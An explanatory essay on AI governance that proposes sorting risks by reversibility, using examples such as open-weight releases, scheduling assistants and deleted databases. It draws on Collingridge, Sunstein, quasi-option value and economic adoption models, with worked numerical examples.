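# Sorting AI risks by reversibility, with sandboxes for recoverable harms and prior approval for irreversible acts

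## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Sorting by reversibility is an approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) in which the rules for an act depend on whether anyone could undo its bad results. Regulators would let people try things whose failures are recoverable, and correct those failures as they appear. They would require permission before any act that nobody can undo.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to schedule appointments. The assistant double-books a doctor every Tuesday and drops some bookings. Staff notice within a week or so, phone the patients, and switch the assistant off until the supplier has fixed it. Now suppose a company trains a very capable model and posts it online for anyone to download. A month later, a researcher finds that the model can competently help someone make a dangerous virus. The company can take the file off its website, but it can't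 delete the copies on other people's computers and probably doesn't know who has them.

In its simplest form, the proposal would let the clinic proceed and repair what goes wrong, but require the company to get permission before it posts the file.

Published versions of the proposal are more elaborate. The preprint *Beyond Remediation*, for example, has four tracks. Ordinary remedies cover product failures that someone can put right. Irreversible harm that stays local falls under strict liability, meaning the responsible party pays whether or not it was at fault. Where irreversible harm spreads through society, as mass misinformation might, developers have to build in precautions beforehand. Economic policy deals with jobs lost because automation works as intended. The precautions are design requirements, such as human oversight and records of where content came from, not permits. Someone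 could therefore accept sorting harms by reversibility and still prefer a different kind of early rule to prior approval.

### Model weights and who holds them

The company posted the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what output the model gives for a given input. A large model has many billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls models with publicly available weights "open-weight" models. The more familiar term "open source" usually overstates what has been released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still change the model a great deal by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on data they choose), which costs far less than the original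 training.

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider can monitor use, limit how fast people use the model, cut off abusers, update the safeguards, or shut the model down. The provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove its safety mechanisms, build it into a software agent and pass the result on without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot ensure that every existing copy gets the update, as the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out.

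Licence terms do little to fill the gap. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users used Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's licence forbade it.

Releasing a hosted model is only partly reversible, because the provider can switch it off but can't undo what people have already done with its answers. Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power more widely and making safety research possible. Requiring permission to publish weights therefore has a drawback, whatever one thinks of the danger.

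### Rules before harm, rules after it, and supervised trials

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before any harm happens and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes licences, tests before deployment and limits on a model's capabilities as ex ante measures, and incident reports and duties to take down content as ex post ones. Tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is both, because compensation is paid after the harm but the fear of paying it makes companies more careful beforehand. Prior approval is a demanding kind of ex ante rule, since the act may not go ahead until a named body permits it. After-the-fact correction is ex post and covers withdrawal, repair, compensation and penalties.

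Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard or impossible to reverse, as with election interference, because voters can't take back their votes. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a rule based on a bad prediction will restrict a lot of harmless activity. Responding after harm occurs lets society learn what the real problems are, but people suffer from them in the meantime.

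They also point out that speed and the question of who pays complicate any simple sorting. A convincing fake video can go viral in the last days of a campaign, when a remedy that takes weeks would come too late. Developers are the first to bear the cost of complying with ex ante rules, and they typically pass it on to customers. When harm occurs, the victims bear it first and then have to seek compensation through a slow and uncertain legal process. Many of them can't afford a lawyer, so a loss that is recoverable in principle can still be permanent for the person who bears it.

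A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a regulator relaxes or clarifies the rules for named participants. A health regulator might let the supplier of the scheduling assistant run it in three clinics for six months, on condition that staff report every lost booking. Programmers also use "sandbox" to mean a computer system cut off from the outside, where they can run software without putting anything important at risk. That is a technical set-up with no legal content, and "isolated test environment" is a clearer name for it.

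Confusing a regulatory sandbox with an isolated test environment matters in practice. The trial in the three clinics affects real patients and their appointments, and it is tolerable only because staff can correct most failures. A dangerous result in an isolated test environment should hurt nobody if the isolation holds, so it is a natural place to examine a model before deciding whether to release it. Published weights are a poor fit for a regulatory sandbox because the regulator could not end the trial after six months.

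### Where the idea comes from

Much of the reasoning goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control, and it is also known as the Collingridge dilemma.

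Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed the car's design fairly easily, but they could not foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge calls this growing resistance to change "entrenchment".

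He held that people who develop a new technology decide under ignorance, meaning that they can't even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Since mistakes are certain, he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can find out quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, the mistake does little harm, and they can undo that harm quickly and at little expense.

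Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge used "control cost" for the expense of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can know that expense in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice turns out badly. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. These projects have long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. They may run cheaply at scale, but reversing one that fails is very expensive. Collingridge concluded that people ought to avoid decisions they can't take in small steps.

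An open-weight release is a harder case than the car. The car took decades to become entrenched, and governments could have stepped in at many points. A developer that publishes weights gives up control on the day of publication, when it knows least about what others will do with the model, so both halves of the dilemma apply at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that improvements made after release can take a model's abilities well beyond what evaluators saw beforehand.

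Sorting AI risks by reversibility is appealing partly because it seems to need less foresight than sorting by expected harm. Ranking AI systems by the damage they'll do requires a forecast, but it might be possible to tell whether a mistake would be repairable just by looking at the system. Collingridge made a similar claim about flexibility, writing that one can judge it from the system itself, without information about how the system will interact with its environment.

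Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without estimating how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. That estimate is least reliable early in a technology's development, which is when Collingridge most wanted flexibility. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, the less correctable path may be more reasonable. He makes a milder recommendation, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

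Croy seems right about this, and his point also applies to model weights. Anyone can tell in advance that published weights can't be recalled. Whether that justifies requiring a permit depends on what the model can do and what people are likely to do with it, which regulators would still have to forecast. The reversibility test does narrow the forecasting, since regulators could concentrate on the acts where a wrong guess would be permanent.

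Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, reaches a similar principle from a very different starting point. He defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that engineers discover what fails and how to fix it through trial and error, so rules that forbid experiments also keep engineers from learning. The resulting losses are easy to miss because they are products that nobody made. For most AI failures, he would rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

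Thierer argues against the precautionary principle. The American Enterprise Institute, in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), describes it as the view that scientific uncertainty about a new technology justifies strict regulation of its release, especially where serious or irreversible damage could occur. Thierer describes a stricter version, in which innovators must prove that their inventions will cause no theoretical harm.

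Even so, in the 2022 essay he allows the most extreme precautionary controls, but only for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet it. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he gave nearly the same list, but with "and" instead of "or": "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

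The difference between "or" and "and" matters a lot for model weights, though it would be unfair to read too much into one word in an interview. A released model might one day help somebody build a weapon. That harm would be irreversible and perhaps catastrophic, but it is probably not immediate and, for any given model, may not be highly probable. The developer might well need permission under the "or" reading but wouldn't under the "and" reading.

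Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would restrict far more than Thierer would. They want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, while he calls attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation". But they also reject a blanket rule on open weights and would instead weigh the costs and benefits. If a model may be able to help create weapons of mass destruction, they want thorough testing and independent evaluation before release, because publication is permanent. So people who disagree about most AI regulation can agree that irreversible harm deserves special treatment. They still disagree about how likely a harm has to be before it gets that treatment, which is probably the larger part of the dispute.

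Winter and Bullock take a related position in *Radical Optionality*. They think heavy regulation now would be premature, but that waiting until the risks are unmistakable would be too late because governments need years to build competent institutions. They want the state to start on reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and the capacity to test models. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open, but applies it to the government's choices rather than the engineer's.

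### What a sorting rule has to settle

A government that adopted the proposal would have to decide how to sort acts, who sorts them, and what happens when they get it wrong.

Sorting is harder than the examples of the clinic and the downloadable file suggest. Suppose the assistant drops a booking for an urgent scan, and a tumour grows for two months before anyone notices. The clinic can switch the assistant off in a minute, but it can't undo the delay. A student who publishes the weights of a small, weak model can't take them back, but the release may never hurt anybody. Sorting these cases by the act alone will give different results from sorting them by the harm.

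Whoever sorts the risks needs to understand the model, and the people who understand it best usually work for the company that wants to release it. A regulator has less to gain from a lenient classification but also knows less about the model.

Under-classification means putting an act under lighter rules than its risk warrants, and over-classification means putting it under stricter ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) plans for under-classification. It has a "red zone" for models whose release a developer should suspend. If a model turns out to belong there after its weights are public, the framework relies only on responses by the wider ecosystem, because the developer can't reverse the release. Over-classification is easier to correct in principle, since a regulator can grant the permit later, but it is harder to notice. If the clinic had given up on its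 scheduling assistant because it needed a permit, its patients would have kept waiting on the phone, and nobody would have recorded that as a harm caused by the rule.

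## What makes an act or a harm irreversible

When people call something irreversible, they may mean that nobody can stop it, that nobody can undo its effects, or that nobody can compensate the people it hurt. Anyone writing a rule that sorts risks by reversibility has to choose among these meanings, because an act or harm is often irreversible in one sense but not in another.

### Stopping, undoing and compensating

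After studying nuclear power in India, France and the United States, Bergen (2017) argues in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* that a technology is reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. A country that closes all its reactors has met the first condition but still has the radioactive waste. Officials who plan underground waste stores make a similar distinction between "reversibility", the ability to go back on decisions while setting up the store, and "retrievability", the ability to get the waste out again.

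Bergen starts from sixteen conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel drew up for trying out new technologies responsibly in society. The last condition, "reversibility of harm or, if impossible, compensation of harm", makes compensation a fallback for harm that nobody can undo.

Suppose a company runs a medical adviser on its own servers. The adviser tells a patient that her chest pain is indigestion, and she dies that night. The company can switch off the adviser by morning and pay her family, but neither step brings her back, and few people would say the money fully compensates them.

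The student with the small, weak model is in the opposite position. She can't recall it, but if it only writes limericks, it does no harm that would need to be undone or compensated.

Some harms can't be undone but can be compensated. If an AI travel agent books a man onto the wrong flight and he misses a weekend away, nobody can give him that weekend back, but a refund and a free trip next month may satisfy him completely. An act can also be irreversible even when the harm it causes can be undone. If a published model fills a hobby forum with advertisements, the developer can't stop people from running the model, but the forum's moderators can delete every advertisement.

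An irreversible act is a step that the actor can't take back without unacceptable sacrifice. An irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can repair or fully compensate for. Either can occur without the other. Publishing the limerick model is an irreversible act that causes no irreversible harm, while the patient's death is an irreversible harm caused by a service that its provider could stop at any time.

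Courts already have to decide when money is enough to make up for a harm. In the United States, a judge will grant a preliminary injunction, which halts an act until the court has decided the case, only if the plaintiff is otherwise likely to suffer "irreparable harm". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses this test in two papers. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes a loss as irreparable if nothing will restore the earlier state of affairs, or if the available remedies are not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. The man who missed his weekend might have missed his father's last birthday, and the travel company could not tell that from the booking.

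In 1987, the US Supreme Court rejected some lower courts' presumption that environmental harm is irreparable, as Sunstein (2008) describes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. But the Court also said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". Sunstein points out that it didn't explain why money is inadequate.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

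Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible effects lie on a continuum, so the useful question is how much reversal would cost. People can often restore even a lost forest if they spend enough.

Shu and Wei (2026) apply this idea to AI in the preprint *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They call a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, and they count physical, strategic, legal, financial and political costs. Their examples include using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads itself. They would deny AI systems the authority to carry out such decisions. But their definition sets no figure for "large", so whoever applied the rule would have to pick one, and a small difference in expected cost could then determine whether an AI system had authority over a decision.

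Recovery time matters as well as cost, and scientists have measured it in different ways. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its definition of irreversibility between its fifth and sixth reports. The fifth report defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In the sixth, natural recovery had to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

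The IPCC wrote these definitions for the climate, but the difference between them matters for software too. Suppose a faulty update takes a second to install and a day to remove. Under the older test, the fault is irreversible even for an office that can wait until tomorrow, which seems absurd. Under the newer test, the fault is reversible for the office but irreversible for an intensive care unit that can't wait that long. However, someone has to decide whose time scale to use.

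Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility "relative" when it depends on a human time scale in this way, and "categorical" when no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction. They reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the idea of irreversibility or reversibility, and 74.7% never defined it. Regulators who borrow the word from environmental science will therefore not find a settled meaning there.

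Reversal can also be partial. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour spilled on a kitchen floor. A brush picks up most of it, but finding the last particle is virtually impossible. Calling the spill irreversible for that reason would be silly, so the chance of a perfect clean-up is a poor measure of reversibility. But the example works because a little leftover flour doesn't matter. If a list of informants' names leaked, a single copy that nobody could find might still expose them.

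Someone must also be able to carry out the reversal. A large hospital with its own engineers can repair corrupted patient records over a weekend, while a village doctor with the same problem may have to rebuild them from paper. A patient who finds a false diagnosis in her file usually can't correct it herself and has to persuade someone who can. Sometimes people are able to reverse a harm but unwilling to do so. Buhr and colleagues note that reversibility often depends on costs and public support, so a harm may be called irreversible partly because people have decided not to pay to reverse it.

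Finally, some effects keep growing after their cause has stopped. Climate scientists speak of a tipping point when a change becomes self-perpetuating beyond some threshold. A computer worm is also self-perpetuating. Even if its author deletes the original file and unplugs the computer, the copies on other machines will keep replicating. A system may also show hysteresis, which means that removing the pressure that tipped it isn't enough to bring it back, and people have to push further in the other direction.

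A harm can be easy to reverse in one respect and hard to reverse in another. Removing the worm from a single computer might be quick, inexpensive and complete, while removing it from every computer is hopeless. Two people can disagree about how reversible a harm is and both be right if they don't specify for whom, by when and how completely.

### Losing a choice and losing something irreplaceable

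In 2013, the ecological economist Aviel Verbruggen linked irreversibility to long duration, a high cost of undoing the change, and the loss of something hard to substitute. The last is a separate issue from the first two, since something can be gone for ever and still be easy to replace.

Sunstein builds his account around this difference. His first conception of irreversibility comes from environmental economics and concerns lost choices. He observes that people would do a great deal to keep open the possibility of having another child, even if they aren't sure they want one. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. On this view, a step is troubling because it closes off choices that people might want once they have learned more, and it can be sensible to give something up to keep those choices open.

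The second conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no real substitute. When a species of tiger dies out, people who mourn it are mourning the tiger rather than a lost option, and they never valued it in the way they value money. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that no single scale captures what is valuable about them and about everything else. He adds that they aren't infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species and will take some precautions for their children but not all.

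The first of the two conceptions supports paying extra for flexibility, with the amount depending on the facts. Under the second, decision-makers should remember what kind of thing is at stake, but no particular policy follows, and Sunstein admits that this conception is hard to put into practice.

Publishing a model's weights fits the first conception best. The developer gives up the option to correct or withdraw the model later, which is a real loss even if the model turns out to be harmless. The patient's death fits the second. It also ended all her options, but that is a poor description of the harm.

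Keeping options open isn't always good, either. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and constitutions, which limit what later governments may do. A hospital may prefer to build its systems on a downloaded model because the developer can't withdraw it.

### Some hard cases

**A deleted database.** An AI coding agent runs a command that wipes a shop's customer records. If the shop has a backup from the night before, staff restore the records by lunchtime and lose half a day of orders. If there is no backup, they may recover some records from emails and invoices, but the rest are gone. Whether the same command is reversible depends on whether somebody made a copy, which is a problem for Collingridge's suggestion that one can judge flexibility by looking at the technology itself. A regulator can sometimes make an irreversible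 act reversible by requiring a backup first, but only if somebody has checked that the backup works.

If the records were family photographs, an image generator could produce convincing replacements, but the family would still have lost the originals. That loss is a small-scale example of Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility.

**A leaked secret.** Every leak is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can make people forget what they have read. But a company that leaks its customers' passwords can repair the harm by cancelling the passwords the same afternoon, which makes the leaked list useless. It has no similar remedy if it leaks their HIV test results, because it can't change the facts those results reveal.

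Police arrest a man because a face-recognition system matched him to a shoplifter, and release him the next day when they learn he was at work during the theft. They can drop the case, delete the record and pay damages, but they can't give him back the night or change the fact that his daughter saw him in handcuffs. Whether the harm counts as irreversible depends on how fully it must be undone. Courts routinely award money for lost liberty, but that doesn't show he would have agreed to the arrest in exchange for the money. Delay also makes the harm worse, because a record that the police delete within a day does much less damage than one that employers find for years.

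**Many small harms.** Shu and Wei show how many fairly safe actions can add up to a dangerous total. If each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* actions does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, ten thousand actions give a probability of about 1%. A million actions give about 63%, and three million give about 95%, yet a regulator who examined the actions one at a time would approve them all.

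Independence is a strong assumption because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their failures may come in clusters. For the same *p*, clustering makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but when something does, it may go wrong in thousands of places at once. A backup plan that can handle one failure a month might not help with that many simultaneous failures.

Small harms can also accumulate without any element of chance. Sunstein reports Judge Richard Posner's argument that greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, so their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. Each tonne makes almost no difference, but the total is very hard to remove. Similarly, an AI writing assistant might give millions of pupils slightly worse habits. A teacher could correct any one pupil, but there are too few teachers to correct them all.

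A product can become hard to withdraw once a market depends on it. Suppose nearly every clinic in a country adopts the same scheduling assistant. The clinics lay off their receptionists, rival suppliers close, and other software comes to rely on the assistant's data. The provider can still switch the assistant off in a minute, but patients across the country would miss appointments, so a regulator would hesitate to order a shutdown.

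This is Collingridge's entrenchment, which economists call path dependence. Bergen describes the mechanism as positive feedback, in which each new user makes the leading product more attractive to the next user, or its rivals less attractive. Larger production may lower the price, a bigger network may be more useful to join, or people may get better at using the product. If this continues long enough, the technology becomes "locked in". No single purchase was an irreversible act, and there may be no date on which stopping became impractical. A judgment of reversibility made only once, at launch, would therefore later become false.

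Psychology can also make a decision harder to reverse. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about US agencies that start a project before studying its environmental effects. Breyer thought officials are less willing to tear down something they have nearly built, so a late study may change nothing even if it finds serious damage. He treated that risk as a harm in its own right and a reason for courts to consider halting the work early.

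### The objection that everything is irreversible

Sunstein himself raises the most basic objection, which is that every event is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that afternoon is gone. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil during those years. Any act becomes irreversible by definition if we describe it narrowly enough, and the word then no longer helps us sort acts.

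The opposite argument, which the literature on environmental ethics connects with work by Mathew Humphrey in 2001, is that people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and money. This would make every change reversible, so it is as unhelpful for classifying changes as the argument that every change is irreversible.

The word "irreversible" has several meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Buhr and colleagues explain that in thermodynamics, irreversibility is a neutral property of nearly all real processes. In environmental research, the word usually also implies that the change is bad, and sometimes that preventing it is urgent. The tennis example relies on something like the thermodynamic sense, while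 a regulator worried about irreversible harm uses the evaluative one.

That clears up the confusion but doesn't supply a test. Sunstein replies that permanence is never enough by itself, because the change must also be for the worse and big enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. Losing a very small forest with no wildlife doesn't justify a special principle either, though losing a large one full of animals might. On this reading, he describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier that makes a serious harm more serious. Injunctions likewise require harm that is serious as well as irreparable.

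The reply is convincing, but if irreversibility only amplifies harm, then, as Sunstein concedes, a special principle for irreversible harm is part of a principle about significant or catastrophic harm and is "not especially distinctive". He thinks option value and irreplaceability give the idea some content of its own. Still, regulators would need to estimate severity, which Croy thought nobody could avoid.

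It is also unclear how to weigh permanence against scale. The medical adviser's bad advice killed one patient. Suppose a fault in a bank's AI system freezes the wages of ten million households for three days, and the bank then releases the money and pays each household £40 in compensation, or £400 million in total. This harm affects far more people than the death does, but most of them recover within the week, while the death is permanent.

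If the need for prior approval depends on whether the harm is permanent, the medical adviser needs it and the bank's system doesn't. A recipe app would need it too, because it might leave nuts out of a list of ingredients and kill somebody. Almost anything people use in the physical world could cause a death, so this version of the rule would require permits nearly everywhere. If approval depends on total harm instead, the bank needs a permit and the company with the medical adviser can proceed without one, which seems to treat a death as a small loss. Calling irreversibility an amplifier doesn't settle which version to use, because nobody has said how much it amplifies the harm.

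If ten million households each lose £40, some will also miss the rent or be unable to buy medicine. If only one in a million suffers something that £40 can't put right, that makes ten irreversible harms. Regulators therefore can't safely treat "widespread but repairable" as the mild category, because scale alone can make a recoverable failure partly irrecoverable.

Asking whether anyone can stop the act is more useful than trying to put a price on the death. The company can switch off its AI medical adviser after the first death, provided that somebody traces the death to the advice. If the company had published the adviser's weights, other people could keep running it and more patients could die. The first death is equally permanent either way, but the argument for requiring prior approval is much stronger for publishing the weights, because more people are likely to die before anyone can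 intervene.

Refusing permission can be irreversible too. Sunstein mentions court decisions in which blocking a logging road would have kept people from removing diseased trees, and the infection could have spread. The courts recognised an exception for such cases because the order to protect the forest could itself have caused irreparable damage. Likewise, if the medical adviser would have caught ten heart attacks that local doctors missed, keeping it off the market is irreversible for those ten patients.

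## Why irreversibility can justify waiting

Ten patients would die if regulators kept the medical adviser off the market, so anyone who wants regulators to delay irreversible acts has to explain why delay is worth the harm it causes. Economists worked out an explanation in the 1970s. It assumes that people will learn something useful while they wait, but not that they are unusually cautious or that the harm would be catastrophic.

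### The argument

Irreversibility can justify waiting only if nobody yet knows whether the act will be harmful and people will know more later. The act, such as publishing a model's weights, must also rule out the other options but still be possible after any of them.

Under those conditions, a developer that waits can use whatever people learn in the meantime. Publishing gives up the chance to act on that information, so its expected benefits must exceed its expected harms by enough to make up for that loss.

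Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Planners who preserve land now can still build on it later, but they can't restore a wilderness once it has been developed. If people will learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it has an extra value, which planners will leave out if they ignore the prospect of learning. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Unlike the older idea of option value, which depended on people disliking risk, it applies even to someone who is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100.

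In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often simplify such problems by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, a result he called the irreversibility effect.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, gives the economics a legal form, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Someone who pays £200 to hold a flat for a week while a surveyor inspects it has bought such an option. A regulator who delays a release gets a similar option, but people go without the release's benefits during the delay.

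This is more specific than older versions of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein criticised the principle in general but thought its weaker versions sensible. One is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. The Rio wording leaves open how much a precaution is worth, whereas a regulator considering an option can at least ask what it costs and what it might save.

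*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a separate principle for catastrophes. The principle is based partly on people's failure to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability, and partly on politicians' tendency to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. It also relies on the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. None of these reasons depends on learning anything by waiting, so someone who fears that a published model could help kill millions might want a permit system even if the option argument fails.

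### A worked example

Suppose an AI system can be used for two periods and provides a benefit of 10 in each. There is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it also does 40 of damage each period it is used, for a net value of −30. The decision-maker is risk-neutral and cares equally about both periods.

Before anyone knows the truth, a period of use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. The choices then compare as follows:

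- Release the system now, irreversibly. It stays in use for both periods whatever anyone discovers, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4.
- Wait for one period and learn the truth meanwhile. The first period is worth 0. In the second, there is an 80% chance that the system is safe, and people use it only if it is. The total is 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Run a reversible trial that reveals the truth after one period. The first period is worth 2, as with an immediate release, and the second is worth 8, because people stop using a dangerous system. The total is 10.
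- Wait for one period and learn nothing. The first period is worth 0, and the second is the same gamble as before, so the total is 0 + 2 = 2.

Henry's planner, working with averages, would compare 4 from releasing the system now with 2 from waiting, and would release it. But if the planner will learn during the wait whether the system is harmful, waiting is worth 8. It gives up an average of 2 in the first period but avoids a 20% chance of losing 30 in the second, which is worth 6. That 6 is the quasi-option value, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and waiting without it.

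The example also shows how much higher the bar for an irreversible act should be. If *p* is the chance of danger, releasing now is worth 2 × (10 − 40*p*), and waiting to learn the truth is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one in seven, or about 14%. The prospect of learning therefore lowers the acceptable chance of danger to about 14%, from the 25% that would be acceptable if nobody expected to learn anything. At 10%, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9, so the developer should go ahead even though the release is irreversible.

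Learning doesn't have to be certain, either. If the chance of learning the truth during the wait is *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is above one third. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if testers have an even chance of discovering the danger, but not if nobody examines the model.

Now suppose the danger shows up only when people use the system. Waiting is then worth 2 and the irreversible release is worth 4, so releasing is better. The danger and the irreversibility are the same as before, but the advice changes because people learn from use instead of tests. A reversible trial would be even better, if one is possible.

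### Learning from the passage of time

Several economists have built fuller models of how to regulate a new technology, with different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector that has already switched has some chance of being unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it proved harmful to students' learning.

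In this model, people learn about the danger only as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes people more confident that there won't be one. Suppose there is a 20% chance at the start that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect how fast people learn.

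Acemoglu and Lensman derive a condition for when a sector should switch, which one can write as

gain from using the technology now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and *L* is the loss it would suffer over the whole future from being stuck. If a sector could always go back, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better than the old one. This is a very clear case for sorting by reversibility, partly because a sector that can go back in the model does so instantly, before it suffers any damage.

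Because *μ* falls over time, more sectors should gradually switch, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Under conditions that Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable, adoption should be slow at first and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

They also find that, after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total.

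The option argument by itself shows only that society should wait, and a developer that expected to pay for all the damage would have good reason to wait even without a permit system. Acemoglu and Lensman argue for regulation because private companies bear only part of the damage and so adopt the technology too fast. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such precise taxes, it may help to ban the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk has fallen.

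### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans thinks this conclusion depends heavily on that model's assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers over time, whether or not anyone uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover dangers through use. In his model, if half the potential users adopt a dangerous system, there is a 50% chance that they discover the danger.

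The worked example fits his model and illustrates his finding that when adoption is reversible, society should often adopt at full scale at once, even if it expects to lose by doing so at first. At a 30% chance of danger, the first period is worth 10 − 12 = −2. But the trial reveals whether the system is dangerous, so the second period is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The total is 5, compared with 0 for never trying the system. The trial remains worthwhile until the chance of danger reaches 40%, even though use brings an average loss once that chance exceeds 25%.

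With irreversible adoption, Gans concludes that optimists should slow down, while some pessimists should speed up. Go back to the 20% chance of danger, and suppose that a share *x* of users adopts irreversibly in the first period. Everyone else joins in the second unless the danger has shown itself. The expected total is

2 × (1 + *x*) + 6*x* × (1 − *x*)

The total value is the average value of use plus the value of detecting the danger while some people can still choose not to adopt. It is highest, at about 4.7, when two thirds of users adopt, compared with 4 if everybody adopts immediately and 2 if nobody does. An optimist who would otherwise have released the system to everyone should therefore withhold it from some users.

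For a pessimist who sees a 26% chance of danger, an irreversible release to just under half of users has an expected gain of about 1.4, because of what can be learned from it. Use itself loses a little on average at those odds, so a pessimist who expected to learn nothing would never release the system.

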